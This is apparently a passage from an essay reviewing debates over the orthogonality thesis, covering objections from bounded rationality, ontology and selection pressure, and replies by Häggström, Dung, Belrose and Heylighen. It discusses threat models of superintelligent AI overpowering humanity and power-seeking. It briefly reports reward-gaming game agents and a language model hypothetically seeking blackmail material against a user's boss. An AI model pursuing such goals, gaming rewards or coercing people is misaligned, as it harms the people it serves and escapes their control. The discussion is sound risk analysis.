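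One commenter replied that Arbital's definition already allows for this, because a goal whose best policy depends on an undecidable statement is intractable to that extent. This seems right when the agent is unsure how to achieve its goal, but less convincing when further thought changes what the agent thinks the goal is.

Taylor also doubts that beliefs and values separate cleanly, and gives a mathematical argument that an agent's behaviour can't show how much of it comes from each. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 1/2 chance of rain. She values having an umbrella at 6 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, and having none at 0 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't. The umbrella has an expected value of 5 and going without has 4, so she takes it. Ben thinks the chance of rain is 2/3 but cares half as much about what happens when it rains. His expected values are 10/3 and 8/3, exactly two-thirds of Anna's,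 so he takes the umbrella too. Taylor suggests that if intelligence constrains beliefs, it probably constrains values as well. But if Anna's forecast is right, Ben will be wrong about the weather more often than she is, and someone who could look inside their heads might be able to tell them apart. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from bounded rationality.

The objection from ontology is that a goal has to be defined in terms of some set of categories, and an agent will usually change its categories as it becomes more intelligent. A paperclip is a natural category for a mind at roughly the human level, but it might seem arbitrary to a mind that thought in terms of some deeper physics. Taylor compares the problem to discovering that a house has more rooms than you believed, connected in different ways. You can adapt your old map to the new layout, but there may be no uniquely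 correct way to do it.

One commenter answered that the lack of a satisfactory method so far is very weak evidence that none exists. Another reply is that the hired superintelligence has the same problem, since it also needs to know what counts as a paperclip. Unlike the paperclip maximizer, it can ask the aliens. But if the maximizer has to settle some borderline cases arbitrarily, it ends up with a slightly different goal, which it could pursue just as efficiently.

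Taylor's objection from reuse is that some goals use structures the mind already has. If a mind already uses certain algebraic structures to understand the world, a goal about those structures might take only 300 additional bits to describe, instead of 1,000 from scratch. The sum in Taylor's equation would then be too high, and some combinations of mind and goal would be more natural than others. I think this refutes the equation as an exact rule. But the strong form denies only that unusual goals add difficulty, so it can still hold if some goals need fewer additional bits, unless this reuse also makes an agent noticeably faster.

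Taylor guesses, very roughly, that intelligence and values are 3 degrees from complete convergence, while one commenter suspects 60 degrees. Taylor admits that it isn't clear what question such an estimate is meant to answer.

### Whether competition would remove paperclip maximizers

In April 2026 the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace published *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay influenced by the philosopher Nick Land. It accepts that a paperclip maximizer is possible and a superintelligence need not share human morality. It mainly argues that among competing agents that improve themselves, those whose goals involve intelligence itself have an advantage.

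On this view, a paperclip maximizer has to keep translating between physics and the crude human category "paperclip", and has to reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive, while its rivals don't have to do either. lumpenspace grants that the maximizer can do science for instrumental reasons, but denies that this settles whether its motives would survive competition.

A small disadvantage matters more in a long contest of this kind than in Christiano's single race. Suppose two populations of agents start at the same size, but one grows 5% more slowly. When the faster population has doubled a hundred times, the slower one has doubled ninety-five times and makes up about 3% of the total.

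A commenter objected that the strong form is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design from scratch, perhaps in a universe with no competitors. Competition makes some goals more common than others, but that is consistent with the thesis. I think this answers the claim about selection. The extra work of translation needs a separate answer, because a carefully designed agent would also have to do it, and extra work to keep a goal counts against the strong form. But an agent that seeks only intelligence avoids this work by not making paperclips, and it would have to translate too if somebody hired it to make them.

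Another commenter doubted that new categories disturb goals very much, because physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a course on quantum mechanics. Someone else pointed out that losing belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal, and lumpenspace asked whether a college course makes students orders of magnitude smarter. The commenter who gave the physics example answered that if only a huge increase in intelligence changes goals, the change of categories may not be the cause. The example shows that a mind can keep its goals through at least one large change in how it understands the world, but it doesn't show what would happen after a thousand such changes.

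Competition might not favour intelligence. Ants are extremely successful without much of it, and one reader of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete very smart ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

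According to lumpenspace, the crux is that a paperclip maximizer might need to win only once. If it gained power quickly enough, it could eliminate its rivals before selection had time to work. In reply, lumpenspace argues that a lone ruler would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully predict, all of which take intelligence. But an agent could do these things for the sake of paperclips, and with no rivals left it could survive doing them a little inefficiently.

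## Which form the argument for AI risk needs

An unusual goal might make an agent somewhat less capable without making it safe. How much the loss matters depends on the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which combines three claims:

- A very intelligent AI will not become benevolent automatically.
- An AI with harmful goals could be capable enough to be dangerous.
- The AI that people actually build is likely to have harmful goals.

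*AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses orthogonality only to conclude that AIs are "not automatically nice". Its case for expecting disaster also relies on the difficulty of aiming a superhuman AI at the right goal and on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources and power.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, separates the claims in much the same way but concludes more cautiously that if most final goals lead to power-seeking and alignment is hard, we shouldn't be extremely confident, before releasing a capable new AI, that we have trained power-seeking out of it. Someone could accept this and still think the AI will probably be harmless. But even a modest chance of disaster may justify precautions, so the case for worrying doesn't require harmful goals to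 be likely.

### What each claim needs

The weak form is enough to show that benevolence isn't automatic, because a single exception refutes the inevitablists.

The claim about capability needs more than the weak form. The program that simulates every course of action satisfies the weak form, but it isn't a threat because no computer can run it. A dangerous AI has to work on real hardware, against people who would try to stop it. If wanting paperclips made every agent a million times slower, the weak form would still be true, but paperclip maximizers would probably be harmless.

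The strong form rules out any such penalty, but the risk argument can tolerate some. Suppose an AI needs twice our planning ability to overpower us, and the best possible AI has ten times our ability. A paperclip maximizer that lost half its ability because of its goal would still have five times ours, so the strong form would be badly wrong but the danger would remain. Dung adds, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, that an AI might overpower humanity by being better than us in a few strategically important areas, without being superintelligent. The margin shrinks if well-meaning AIs of similar ability oppose the dangerous one, and Christiano's figures for a race between projects are then a better guide.

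The risk argument also doesn't need to hold for as many goals as the strong form covers. Even if the goal of making paperclips severely limited an AI's capabilities, there would still be reason to worry if the goal of hoarding computers did not.

Neither form shows that harmful goals are likely, because that depends on how engineers choose among possible minds, not only on which minds are possible. Suppose only one of a million possible superintelligences cares about people. A blind pick would almost certainly miss it, but engineers don't pick blindly, and their methods might find it nine times in ten or never.

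### Why the thesis is also a reason for hope

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives two practical reasons to care about orthogonality. The first is that it is possible to build a nice AI, at least to the extent that you could say how to be kind to someone if you were paid a billion dollars for it. If every AI ended up with its own survival as its only goal, there would be no point in trying to give one better goals. The second is that an attempt to build a nice AI can fail, and the AI will not then become nice on its own.

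To turn this into practical advice, Yudkowsky needs claims about what people can build. "Implementation dependence" is the claim that the methods people could use to develop AI are varied enough to produce both AIs that share our values and AIs that don't. Yudkowsky treats it as central to the argument that solving the alignment problem is both necessary and possible.

Value loadability goes further than implementation dependence, because it means people can choose an advanced AI's goals. Suppose two laboratories use different methods, and one gets a kind AI and the other a hostile one, but nobody could have predicted which. Implementation dependence would be true, but nobody would yet be able to choose an AI's values. With a value-loadable design and a good description of what to value, engineers could give an AI those values. Neither the weak form nor the strong form implies that people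 can create such a design.

Christiano thought human values were more likely to handicap an AI than a goal of making paperclips, and he commented that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news, perhaps very bad news. Yudkowsky reports one version of this worry, in which a powerful AI that retrains its own parts can properly supervise only goals about its sensory data, so it might be unable to keep caring about people outside the machine. The failure of the strong form would be reassuring only if harmful goals were harder for an AI to keep and pursue than kind ones.

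### Possibility and probability

Critics accuse defenders of the thesis of arguing that something is possible and then treating it as likely. The name contributes to this, because "orthogonal" can mean "uncorrelated" in statistics. But variables plotted on perpendicular axes can still be correlated, as height and weight are. Neither form of the thesis implies that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, which would mean that an agent's intelligence would be no evidence about its likely goals. One commenter points out that independence would make superintelligences just as likely as humans to have goals about phlogiston or souls.

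A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss AI risk, ran two small polls to see how common the confusion is. In one, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. In the other, which worded the question differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible.

These results are weak evidence, partly because so few people voted. Some voters in the first poll may also have taken "no relationship" to mean that intelligence doesn't logically imply any particular goal, which is a fair reading of the thesis. In the second poll, an early comment called the statistical interpretation clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing it. The critic guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis misread it, but that range is too wide to be very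 useful.

Nora Belrose, who called the orthogonality thesis trivial, false or confused, accuses Bostrom of inferring in *Superintelligence* that something is probable because it is possible. Belrose argues that he would otherwise have little need to bring up such a weak claim.

Bostrom first warns that we can't "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will necessarily share values such as benevolence or scientific curiosity. The weak form is enough to support this warning. He then says that building a superintelligence that values only calculating the digits of pi is no less possible, and "technically a lot easier", than building one that values human welfare. He concludes that the first superintelligence may have some such "random or reductionistic" final goal unless people take particular care to prevent it.

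On a close reading, this doesn't commit the error, because Bostrom gets from "possible" to "may" by adding that simple goals are "easier" to build in. But the thesis doesn't support that claim. He also has to assume that developers will end up with whatever is easiest, although hardly anyone would pay for a superintelligence that only calculates pi. The commenter who defended him against Belrose also disagreed with this part of his argument, and thought he deserved some blame for not warning readers about the fallacy.

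The weak form is also substantial enough to be worth stating. Yudkowsky once argued that we should build a superintelligence because it would help us achieve the meaning of life, whatever that turned out to be. He later changed his mind, partly because of his thinking about orthogonality.

Belrose also thinks the strong form is false. On this view, knowledge and skills favour some values over others, and some goals are much harder to instil in an AI because the relevant training data are scarce. For example, developers can train an AI on many helpful conversations, but they have no examples of anyone turning a galaxy into paperclips.

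The defender answered that whether an AI tries to pursue a goal is a different question from how competently it does so. That is true, but Yudkowsky's strong form is partly about competence, so the distinction doesn't answer the objection to it. A better answer is that scarce data are a problem for the people building the AI. They would count against the strong form only if a finished paperclip maximizer needed more data than a superintelligence that the aliens had hired to do the same work. Still, if Belrose is right, training data affect which goals real AIs are likely to have.

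### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the conclusion of the risk argument doesn't follow, because its premises use "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first is true of general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities and more, which a machine would need to escape our control. They think the second is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one already has.

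Using "intelligence" in the general sense throughout the argument doesn't make it work, in their view. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see that there are better ways to spend a life. A machine that surpasses us at everything should be able to do the same.

The argument faces a different problem if it uses instrumental intelligence throughout. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that someone might switch it off, or that more computing power would help it win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can consider these things couldn't also ask whether winning is worth it. They imagine a superhuman Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important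 than me winning at Go". Allowing the first thought but not the second seems arbitrary to them. They accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause great damage if people designed or used it badly.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go program could consider either thought without accepting it. Becoming more intelligent makes you less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "important" means "important for winning at Go", nothing is more important than winning, and a more intelligent program will be less likely to think otherwise.

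A paperclip maximizer could also reflect on its goals. But it would judge a new goal, such as preserving ecosystems, by how many paperclips would result from adopting it. It will nearly always keep its current goal, for the same reason that Gandhi, who doesn't want people killed, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't rise above this narrow standard. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier one, not simply maximizing paperclips. He admits that this is a little circular, because it assumes an agent can have a stable goal of making paperclips.

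That assumption could be false if moral truths change the goals of any mind that understands them. Häggström says this requires that an objective morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that any such agent that knows it will act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, so he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. If the risk is otherwise 10%, and there is a 20% chance that the tall order is true and would keep us safe, the remaining risk is 8%.

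Even a moral superintelligence might not keep us safe. Bostrom considers the possibility that pleasure is all that objectively matters. If that were true, a superintelligence that acted morally might convert our bodies into something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström a possibility between orthogonality and convergence on a single goal. Reflection might lead intelligent agents to one of a handful of stable goals, depending on where they started. The weak form would then be false, since most goals would not be stable, but the risk would remain if any of the stable goals were harmful.

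Dung's simpler reply to Müller and Cannon is that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and have no desire to follow their advice. People sometimes change what look like final goals, but Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as for food and oxygen, which we don't reason ourselves out of. Alternatively, humans and AIs may differ in this respect.

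Some philosophers deny that an agent can understand what is moral without caring about it. According to strong moral internalism, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards some form of internalism, and 65% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. If strong internalism is true and there are objective moral truths that a superintelligence would know, it seems that the superintelligence would have to be motivated to act morally.

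Dung replies that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. A brilliant professor of ethics might feel no motivation to behave well. Internalists can accept this, but they say that the professor's statements about right and wrong don't express genuine moral judgements. They can say the same of a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which Dung describes as "not comforting".

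### Where trained models get their goals

How likely an AI is to have harmful goals depends on how people make it. Dung's main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. Programmers can choose almost any reward and train a system to excel at getting it, even when the resulting behaviour is pointless. For example, some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles endlessly.

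This suggests that skill doesn't dictate goals, at least in narrow tasks. But Dung notes that the rewards can't be too rare, and that nobody knows whether such a wide choice of rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. In Taylor's example, agents learning to play Minecraft fail if rewarded only for beating the game, but do much better with rewards for exploring and finding resources. Training may therefore favour some goals over others, even if a finished agent could pursue any of them efficiently.

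Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models. These models learn to predict text that people have written, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "evil". If a user wants a system that maximizes paperclip production, the model will suggest better machinery and materials, but not human flesh, because that would be a wildly implausible continuation.

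If Heylighen is right, harmful goals are less likely in AI of this kind, but both forms of the thesis could still be true because they allow for other kinds of AI. His argument is also conceptual rather than experimental. A model can predict that people will condemn murder without sharing that value, just as a novelist can write a convincing villain without being cruel. Absorbing human values from text is evidently not enough to rule out harmful plans, since Heylighen concedes that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and says developers should train models not to do such things.

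Heylighen also argues that separating values from intelligence would take a lot of computation, which does challenge the strong form. No agent can examine every possible plan. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, for example, could go in 30^60 (about 4 × 10^88) different ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. To act at all, an agent has to pick out what is relevant and ignore the rest, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Heylighen says that people and language models use a large collection of values to do this filtering. An agent that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would face an impossible amount of calculation.

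But these numbers rule out only exhaustive search, and an agent can pursue a single final goal without it. Chess programs aim only to win, and they beat the best human players without examining 10^88 sequences because they use rules of thumb about which moves deserve attention. Heylighen answers that such rules tend to work for only one type of problem, whereas the real world contains endless types. A paperclip maximizer would need a much broader sense of what matters. It might get one as language models do, by learning from human writing what people pay attention to, without coming to share their goals.
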